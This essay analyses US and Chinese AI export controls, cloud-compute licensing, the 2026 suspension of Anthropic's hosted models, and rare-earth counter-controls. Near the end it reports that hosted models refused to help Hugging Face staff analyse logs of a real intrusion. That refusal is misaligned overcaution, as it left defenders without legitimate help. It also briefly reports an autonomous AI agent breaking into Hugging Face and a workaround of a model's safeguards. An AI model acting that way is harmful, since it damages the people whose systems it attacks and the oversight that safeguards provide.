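Critics of the controls often say that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. DeepSeek is the usual example, because it worked around the slow links between H800 chips. If the controls caused such advances, those advances count against denying chips to China, and so does any increase in China's influence through open-weight models that people everywhere can download.

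*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' behaviour by counting "forks", which are copies of a software project that developers make to modify it. Around major American policy events, forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and adapting them efficiently.

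The difference of 0.131 is real but small, about one additional fork per project every eight weeks. Jin and colleagues describe an association and do not claim to have shown that the controls caused the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls and did not offer it in China, so Chinese developers would have had more reason than Americans to turn to open models even without the controls. Both governments had also encouraged open-source AI before the controls, and companies that are behind often give their products away to attract users.

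Comparing Chinese developers with one another would give better evidence, because some had large stocks of Nvidia chips when the controls began and others had almost none. If scarcity caused the shift, the developers with the fewest chips should have moved furthest towards efficient methods and open release, and those with plenty should have changed little. If both groups behaved alike, competition and fashion would be better explanations than export controls. Researchers could also check whether developers who received H200s in 2026 then put less effort into saving compute.

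The shortage of chips probably did encourage some efficient methods, since people economise on whatever is expensive. But the controls are much less likely to have left China better off overall. Chinese companies are paying to smuggle chips in, which they would not do if the shortage were an advantage.

### What a lead is for

Even a large lead does little for a country that doesn't use it. JPMorganChase's report gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example of what a lead can bring. The model finds software weaknesses that the best human experts have missed, and the bank thinks it could widen the gap between states' abilities overnight. The bank also expects this advantage to be temporary because China will develop comparable technology.

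Suppose a government needs nine months to fix the weaknesses that a new AI model finds in the country's power grid and banks. If it has the model three months before a rival does and repairs start immediately, it will be exposed to attack for six months. If chip controls extend its lead to six months, it will be exposed for three. But if repairs don't start until the rival has the same model, it will be exposed for the full nine months, however long its lead was. The value of the controls therefore depends partly on how soon banks and power companies start repairs.

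A lead that the government wants for economic reasons takes longer to produce benefits. Three years of controls might be enough time for software firms to benefit but far too little for factories.

The US government has not always been clear about which kind of lead it wants. In 2023 BIS wrote mainly about keeping China from developing certain weapons and surveillance systems. In January 2026 it wrote about American leadership in AI, and its conditions for H200 sales are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Selling a limited number of second-best chips is consistent with staying ahead, but it is much harder to reconcile with the 2023 aim, because a chip that could help design a missile in 2023 can still do so in 2026.

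## Controlling access to rented computing and hosted models

A Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one in another country, or pay to use a model that runs on such chips. A government that wants to keep AI from a rival can therefore control who possesses chips, who uses them over a network, and who uses finished models.

Cloud providers rent out computing power and can cut off a customer in minutes, as can companies that run models on their own servers. A seller can't take back chips it has delivered, so a government keeps more leverage over a rival when its companies rent chips to the rival than when they sell them. Renting may also give the government more information. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that American intelligence law lets the government collect information from US cloud providers about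 foreigners abroad. Providers could monitor what customers run, though they generally say they don't.

| What the user has | Can the supplier watch its use? | Can the supplier end its use? | Main US control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | No | Export licences since October 2022 |
| Rented compute | Partly | Yes | Licences for chips going to certain foreign data centres, since November 2026 |
| Access to a hosted model | Yes | Yes | An order covering two models, June 2026 |
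| Downloaded weights | No | No | None for published weights |

For years, the United States controlled chip exports but not chip rental. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS also did not count foreigners' use of ordinary commercial software on American servers as an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

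This left a large gap in the chip controls. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company is elsewhere, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian-owned company that had bought them.

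Chinese companies openly gained access to Nvidia chips abroad. Tan reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers in the region have reserved computing power for five to seven years.

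### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to control where AI chips went worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. The rule would deny chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where each country could import computing power equal to up to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more for buyers who met American security conditions.

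The rule also created a category on the Commerce Control List for model weights. It covered the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but excluded open-weight models. A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to many foreign data centres, but not to answer a foreign user's questions from a server in the United States.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and partner governments had protested, and BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

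BIS left the text in its regulations for another 18 months, causing confusion about which older requirements still applied. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, in November 2026. The United States therefore had a control on model weights in its regulations for almost two years but never enforced it.

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement depends mainly on who uses the computing power rather than on the data centre's country. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips abroad if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS still controls the shipment of the chip and did not declare that renting one out is an export.

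Compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, and they would draw roughly one megawatt. A B300 has about 3.54 times the TPP of an H100, so it takes only about 215 of them, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about three times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 would total almost 20 times.

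A customer could try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Ten sites training one model together would probably count as linked, but they might not if they were unconnected and each used its own copy of a finished model to answer users' questions. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than everyday use.

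Splitting still has limits. Chinese companies had remote access to about a million H100-equivalents before the rule. If the threshold applies to the combined use of all a data centre's Chinese customers, as its wording suggests, the companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres to keep that much compute in blocks of 760.

The rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery. If a data centre bought 5,000 chips for Thai banks, lost the contract and wanted to rent them to a Chinese developer instead, it would need a licence. The rule still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

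BIS added a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent do not need the licence, although the seller must report the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which helps American cloud companies whether or not BIS intended it.

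Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already in transit could arrive under a 30-day exception if they met certain conditions. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

For chips already in a foreign data centre, the threat of future restrictions matters more than the licence. An operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next three generations of chips has a strong reason to comply. One that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose by keeping its Chinese customers, though it might be unable to replace its equipment later. The law firm Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deals are open to dispute, so some operators may challenge them.

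The rule's stated aim is to make it harder for companies in countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the government's new term for AI.

### Reactions and the case against cloud controls

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a sign that America was serious about closing loopholes (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had just left Nvidia. Part of the scandal concerned about $12 billion in chip deals with the company Megaspeed, after reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the text (EconoTimes,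 *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

Cloud companies have apparently begun to lose business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of research by the firm of that name, reports that AI cloud deals worth $12.58 billion have been delayed or cancelled since the rule. This is an early count by one firm, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once operators have licences. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. This fits the rule's design, because a company can split everyday use of a model between small sites much more easily than a training run.

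Tan set out the arguments against cloud controls six months before the rule. One is that Washington can use them only once, so it should wait until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. But a government can approve licences and later refuse them, so it can use the controls more than once. However, once Chinese companies have seen Washington cut off American computing power, they will work harder to replace it, and granting licences again will not undo that.

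Tan also argues that individual rentals are too small to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt frontier models but far too few to train new ones. The argument is much less convincing for Tencent's 15,000 chips, or for all the rentals combined.

Enforcement looks like the harder problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already stretched by its work on physical exports. Cloud providers will have to do most of the checking, but they have a financial incentive to accept what customers tell them. A Chinese customer can rent through a shell company in Singapore and hide its location with a virtual private network. Large, long contracts are easier to investigate, because few companies need thousands of the newest chips for five years and a new firm with no known business would stand out.

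Stricter checks might also push Southeast Asian operators towards Chinese chips. That is unlikely while Huawei is short of memory and has few chips to export, but it may become a serious drawback of the rule after 2028.

### Data centres inside the United States

The rule applies to exports, so it doesn't cover chips that an American company buys for a data centre in Virginia and then rents to a Chinese customer. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that both the Biden and Trump administrations had let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies have probably preferred other countries because American agencies can monitor domestic activity more easily. Restricting only foreign data centres makes American ones more attractive, so Chinese companies may now have to accept that monitoring.

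Closing this gap probably requires a new law. The Remote Access Security Act would define exports to include remote access to controlled technology, so that BIS could regulate cloud services directly, in the United States as well as abroad. Companies that broke the rules could face civil and criminal penalties. The House passed an earlier version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised version in January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats backing the Senate bill. That bill had not become law when Tan wrote in May.

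Deciding which customers and uses to cover is difficult. A Chinese film company might rent a thousand powerful chips to make special effects, while a weapons laboratory might rent a hundred to run a model that someone else trained. A limit based only on the number of chips would cover the film company but not the laboratory. Restricting particular uses instead would require providers to inspect work they have promised to keep private. Tan suggests strict identity checks for firms on the government's lists, audits above a certain amount of compute, and licences only for clusters large enough to train frontier models.

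### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government restricted the use of finished models for the first time. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos models to selected organisations because the models were capable of hacking. That month it released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company says the letter ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

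The Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement through an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department had regularly used them to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese firms, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, but an order covering every foreign person was unprecedented.

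The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the partner was Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said Anthropic refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had exposed only a few minor software weaknesses, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

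If Anthropic was right, the order did little for security, since an attacker could switch to GPT-5.5. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the concern. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the government acted out of spite, but it never published evidence that would settle the matter.

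On 26 June the government let Anthropic give a limited set of vetted users access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access worldwide on 1 July. For almost three weeks, the government had treated Canadian and British companies the same way as Chinese ones, which gave even close allies a reason to worry about depending on American models.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

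The letter raised the question of whether a company exports anything when a model on an American server answers a foreigner's prompt. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that under the existing rules it probably doesn't. The deemed-export rule, which covers foreigners inside the United States, applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to them. BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights, design or code.

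The government's best reply is that access can give away much of the technology through distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this. Harvard Law Review answers that the possibility of copying should not count for more with an AI model than with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, though this takes a lot of work. The rules still do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

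This comparison is convincing for someone who asks Fable ten questions about a tax return. It is weaker for a company that sends ten million questions through thousands of false accounts, because the company may obtain much of the model's capability through distillation. But an order against mass querying would have dealt with distillation without cutting off everyone else.

Rozenshtein suggests another basis for the order. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so working instructions for a cyberattack might be an export when Fable sends them to a foreign user. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter required a licence for the two models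 themselves, not for particular answers.

A control on the weights would have had a stronger legal basis, since a weights file is clearly technology. But the weights never left Anthropic's servers, so this control would have affected only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The letter's legal citations didn't fit its scope either. It cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The Commerce Department also cited its power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which is broader but still applies only to exports. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use, though they may only have wanted to remove any doubt.

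Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued the government on 23 June. A legally doubtful order can evidently work well in the short term, because a company that disobeys risks severe penalties long before a judge rules on it.

### A voluntary review and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before release to check for dangerous cyber abilities and other national security threats. The order expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

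Later that month, the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A staged release does much less damage than a sudden withdrawal, because no company has yet built its work around the new model. It also gives the government much of the control it would have under a licensing law, without requiring it to show that using a model is an export.

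The offer is voluntary, but HSF Kramer warns that refusing is risky when the government can impose export controls at the last minute. Cooperating doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid them. Officials restricted Anthropic's model even though the company had given them a preview and worked with them to reduce the risks. Developers would have a stronger reason to take part if they knew which findings would lead to a restriction, but the government had published no standards when HSF Kramer wrote in late June.

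### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because every user depended on its servers. Moonshot lost that ability with Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, when it published the weights on 27 July 2026. Between the model's announcement on 16 July and that date, people could use it only through hosted services, so Moonshot could have closed accounts or taken the model offline.

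A government can order a company to delete its own copy of a published model, or a website to stop offering the download, but it has no practical way to find every copy on private computers in other countries. US chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Once the model is published, Beijing has no practical way to find every copy abroad either.

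Compute still limits who can use the file. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to own. This is a minor obstacle for a state or a large company. Sixty-four H100s would have a combined TPP of about one million, a twelfth of the November threshold. A Malaysian data centre with no other Chinese customers could therefore rent a Chinese company enough chips to run eleven such systems without needing a licence.

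Published weights also make restricting hosted models less useful. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. If these estimates are right, cutting foreigners off from a hosted model delays a capable attacker by months rather than years.

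### Who has to wait when a developer withholds a model

Commey's paper analyses mathematically whether a developer should publish a dangerous but useful AI model. It separates sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign states, from opportunistic attackers and from the many organisations that must defend themselves. If the developer withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Both may develop their own or wait for a foreign release, and adversaries may also steal the weights.

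In Commey's basic case, adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to get a substitute for the AI model, and defenders take 1.43 years. The analysis assumes that their chance of finding one stays constant over time. After one year, an adversary has a 39 percent chance (e^(−0.95)) of still being without a substitute, and a defender has a 50 percent chance (e^(−0.70)). Publishing the AI model immediately would therefore add more to defenders' abilities than to adversaries', assuming it is equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers would gain nearly its full value because they have few other ways to get such a model.

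The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. If adversaries take five years on average to find one and defenders take eight months, 82 percent of the adversaries but only 22 percent of the defenders would still lack a substitute after a year. Publication would then help the adversaries almost four times as much as the defenders.

Commey also examines giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later. The head start works only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of this is

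μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries 1.05 years (λ = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds 70 percent of the time. If adversaries need only three months (λ = 4), roughly the shortest estimates of the open-weight lag, the figure falls to 38 percent. Extending the head start then hardly helps, because adversaries will usually have found a substitute already. Faster repairs would.

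To compare policies, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3 percent, keeping the AI model under the developer's control in 18.3 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, keeping control with the developer was best in 32.3 percent of cases, about as often as publishing with safeguards.

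The ranking also depends heavily on the benefits of open models outside security. The basic case assumes that safeguarded open release has more than four times the general benefits of controlled access, such as privacy, competition and local control. Commey chose these numbers as illustrations and did not estimate them from data. The calculations are much more useful for identifying what a government should find out than for deciding whether it should allow publication.

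Exemptions that let defenders use restricted models are most useful when a rival state already has an equivalent model. Although withholding another one may still stop opportunistic attackers, it doesn't reduce what that state can do, and defenders lose a tool. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had this problem in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that they ran themselves.

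A government's restrictions can do less harm to defenders if the developer can separate them from other users. In June, Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners, so an order against foreigners also took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from American security teams. The company has since changed its privacy policy so it can collect users' citizenship and nationality, apparently to comply with any such order without cutting off every American.

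## Counter-controls and the position of dependent states

The United States also depends on goods that China controls, above all rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Rare earths are 17 chemically very similar metals. Manufacturers use a few of them, such as neodymium and dysprosium, to make magnets that are unusually strong or keep working at high temperatures. These magnets go into electric cars, the motors that steer missiles, and the lithography machines that print advanced chips.

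### Mining, refining and magnets

Rare earths are fairly common in the earth's crust, and several countries mine them, but refining them is harder. The metals behave so alike that a refinery has to pass a solution of them through hundreds of tanks, each of which separates them only slightly. The ore often contains radioactive thorium too, which makes the waste expensive to handle. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China did about 60 percent of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91 percent of the refining and 94 percent of the magnet production. Until 2025, the owner of the one large American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, sent much of its output to China for refining, so an official who looked only at mines would have badly underestimated American dependence.

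The US Geological Survey valued American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals at only about $170 million in 2024, roughly the price of 4,250 of Nvidia's B300 chips. China would therefore lose very little money by giving up these sales. The buyer may lose far more, since a car maker that cannot get $200 worth of magnets cannot finish a $40,000 car.

### The scare of 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Japanese traders then reported that shipments of Chinese rare earths had stopped. Beijing denied imposing an embargo, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later found no consistent fall in imports in Japanese port records. But China produced about 97 percent of the world's rare earths at the time and had already cut its export quota for the year by about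 40 percent, so buyers panicked. Some prices rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

Buyers then found ways to manage with less. Glass polishers recycled their powders, magnet makers used less dysprosium, and smugglers got around the quotas. A Japanese state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, in return for supplies. Over the following decade, Japan's dependence on China fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. Beijing dropped the quotas after the World Trade Organization ruled against them in 2014.

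Prices had collapsed by then, which helped buyers but ruined some of the new competitors. Molycorp, the company that had reopened Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015. Each buyer saved money by going back to Chinese suppliers, and none had a reason to pay extra to keep a second source in business for everyone else. This is the externality in the dependency logic, and it helps explain why China's hold on refining and magnets was still so strong 15 years later.

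### The controls of 2025 and the truce

In April 2025, after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week.

In October China added five metals to its export controls and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export many products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, so the rule could have covered a $10,000 German motor containing $10 worth of them. The usual American threshold for goods bound for China is 25 percent. Beijing also announced controls on some industrial diamonds and on lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension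 of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

China announced these measures nine days after the United States published its own broad extension of export controls, the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) explains that the rule automatically extended the restrictions on listed firms to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more of them. For example, the rule covered a company if one listed firm owned 30 percent of it and another owned 25 percent.

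The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia had a Chinese owner on the American list, so the rule threatened Nexperia as well. On 30 September the Dutch government took control of the company's major decisions because it feared the owner was moving technology to China. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips, and car makers in several countries ran short of these inexpensive parts.

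Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026. China's April licence requirements and the American chip controls stayed in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending the Affiliates Rule would spare companies only 245 licence applications in a year. The estimate leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying, so it understates the American concession.

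The suspended American rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026. On 9 November the two governments extended their suspensions, both to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of the April 2025 controls that barred 16 American organisations from receiving dual-use goods. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply these organisations.

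A week later, the United States issued its rule on remote access to AI chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry's complaint that the rule interfered with trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

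On 24 November, however, the same ministry extended the suspension of China's 2024 general ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, but that China kept a separate ban on supplying the American military. Beijing apparently did not think the new American rule was worth ending the truce over, though it can let the suspension lapse in January.

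### Which side can hold out longer

Hirschman's test is who loses more from a disruption, and the answer changes with time. Manufacturers use up magnets with every car and missile they build, and many hold only enough stock for a few weeks or months, whereas chips keep working for years. If each country cut the other off tomorrow, American factories would probably start closing long before Chinese developers ran short of compute.

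The United States should be better placed after several years. Refining rare earths and making magnets are old technologies, and companies outside China already do both on a smaller scale. China may need four to more than ten years to replace ASML's most advanced machines. But an American president would face closed factories in the second month, and the prospect of a better position years later would be little help.

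Washington has begun to shorten that period. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, the present owner of Mountain Pass, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years. If the market price falls to $60, the government pays the other $50. It pays nothing in years when the price stays above $110. The guarantee makes it harder for a flood of cheap Chinese material to bankrupt MP Materials, as happened to Molycorp.

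The truce is limited evidence of how well either country could endure a long cut-off, because neither has yet had to live through one. China's threat stopped a new American restriction within weeks but did not remove the older chip controls. Tariffs, farm exports and fentanyl were part of the same bargain, so nobody can tell how much rare earths contributed. The two-month extension suggests that both countries want to avoid a long cut-off, and that neither trusts the other enough to give up its threat.

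### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list. Twenty-three involve AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26.

The draft treats more sensitive technologies more strictly. For example, it would prohibit exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code, but allow licensed exports of AI that helps find software weaknesses. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence and models trained on the state's most sensitive data. The restrictions also cover hardware, including AI chip design and one of Huawei's strengths, the fast connections between chips in large clusters.

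*What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists some of the numerical thresholds, including more than 10^26 training operations, more than two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten most capable models. The abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule also used the figure of 10^26 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold.

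Most foreign customers would notice little change. In answers that Xinhua published the same day, the commerce ministry said that using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface would not count as exporting it, but installing it in a foreign customer's data centre would. The Chinese company could get a licence more or less automatically if it installed the model on its own cloud servers abroad.

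The draft leaves out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Developers who want to publish something new would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it almost as soon as they file. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies that build their own data centres abroad or have chips manufactured there.

One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before they export any technology on the draft list, even if they began the deal earlier. China's Ministry of Commerce applies this duty to selling technology abroad, licensing it to foreign users, and letting a foreigner take control of the Chinese owner (Announcement No. 48, 2026). A foreign investor who buys a start-up in Hangzhou may therefore trigger it without transferring any files. The company must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose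 and at what price. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released models by 22 October.

China's approach to hosted models is the reverse of the American directive of June 2026, which cut off foreign users while the weights stayed on American servers. Beijing's proposal makes commercial sense for a country that wants foreign customers, because it can earn revenue from hosted models without giving up control. An open release earns less but spreads Chinese technology quickly.

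Foreign users are vulnerable because officials can stop making the licence for open releases automatic. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July Chinese authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could close off its open models, although it has not chosen to. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, found the same ambiguity in a speech Xi gave that July, which called for both openness and "security and controllability". Webster concludes that China has not decided how to balance the two. The October draft is consistent with that reading, since it permits nearly everything but gives officials a means of adding restrictions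 later.

### States that make neither chips nor frontier models

Most countries can only respond to decisions that Washington and Beijing make. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an April 2026 index by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, which found that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models. This fits IAPS's estimate that countries outside the United States, China and the European Union have only about 5 percent of AI supercomputer capacity.

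Even that may overstate their independence, because these shares are based on where the machines are, and American companies own many of the data centres in other countries. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid depending on an American cloud company may end up depending on an American chip company instead.

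Governments often call their goal "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from training a frontier model to running a foreign one on local machines. Woodward and Rogoyski think training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly every country. The cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, the largest run would go from $100 million to almost $1.4 billion in three years (2.4³ ≈ 13.8). The country would also need researchers whom the leading companies already employ.

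Catching up with an older model is much easier. Better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after three years the same performance takes about a twenty-third of the compute (2^4.5 = 22.6). The same $100 million model would then cost about $4 million to match, even before counting better chips. A determined country can therefore usually afford to match a model from a few years ago, which is enough for sorting tax records but may not be enough to defend against an attacker with the newest one.

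Britain is rich and has excellent researchers, but it is far behind in computing power. Its main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000, and Europe would have to import all the chips for them.

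The main remaining options are much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski offer the costs below only as rough orders of magnitude.

| Option | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | Mostly political concessions | The supplier's government can break its promise |
| Domestic inference: running models on machines at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips still come from abroad |
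| Adapting open-weight models | Less than $10 million per model | Developers may stop publishing new ones |
| Regional pooling | Up to €200 billion for the EU's programme | Members must agree who gets the machines in a crisis |

Domestic inference and open-weight models work best together. A hospital system that stores a model's weights and owns enough chips to run them can keep using the model even if every foreign company closes the hospital system's accounts. Neither is enough alone, since a large open model like Kimi K3 runs best on dozens of AI chips, and a data centre is of little use without a good model.

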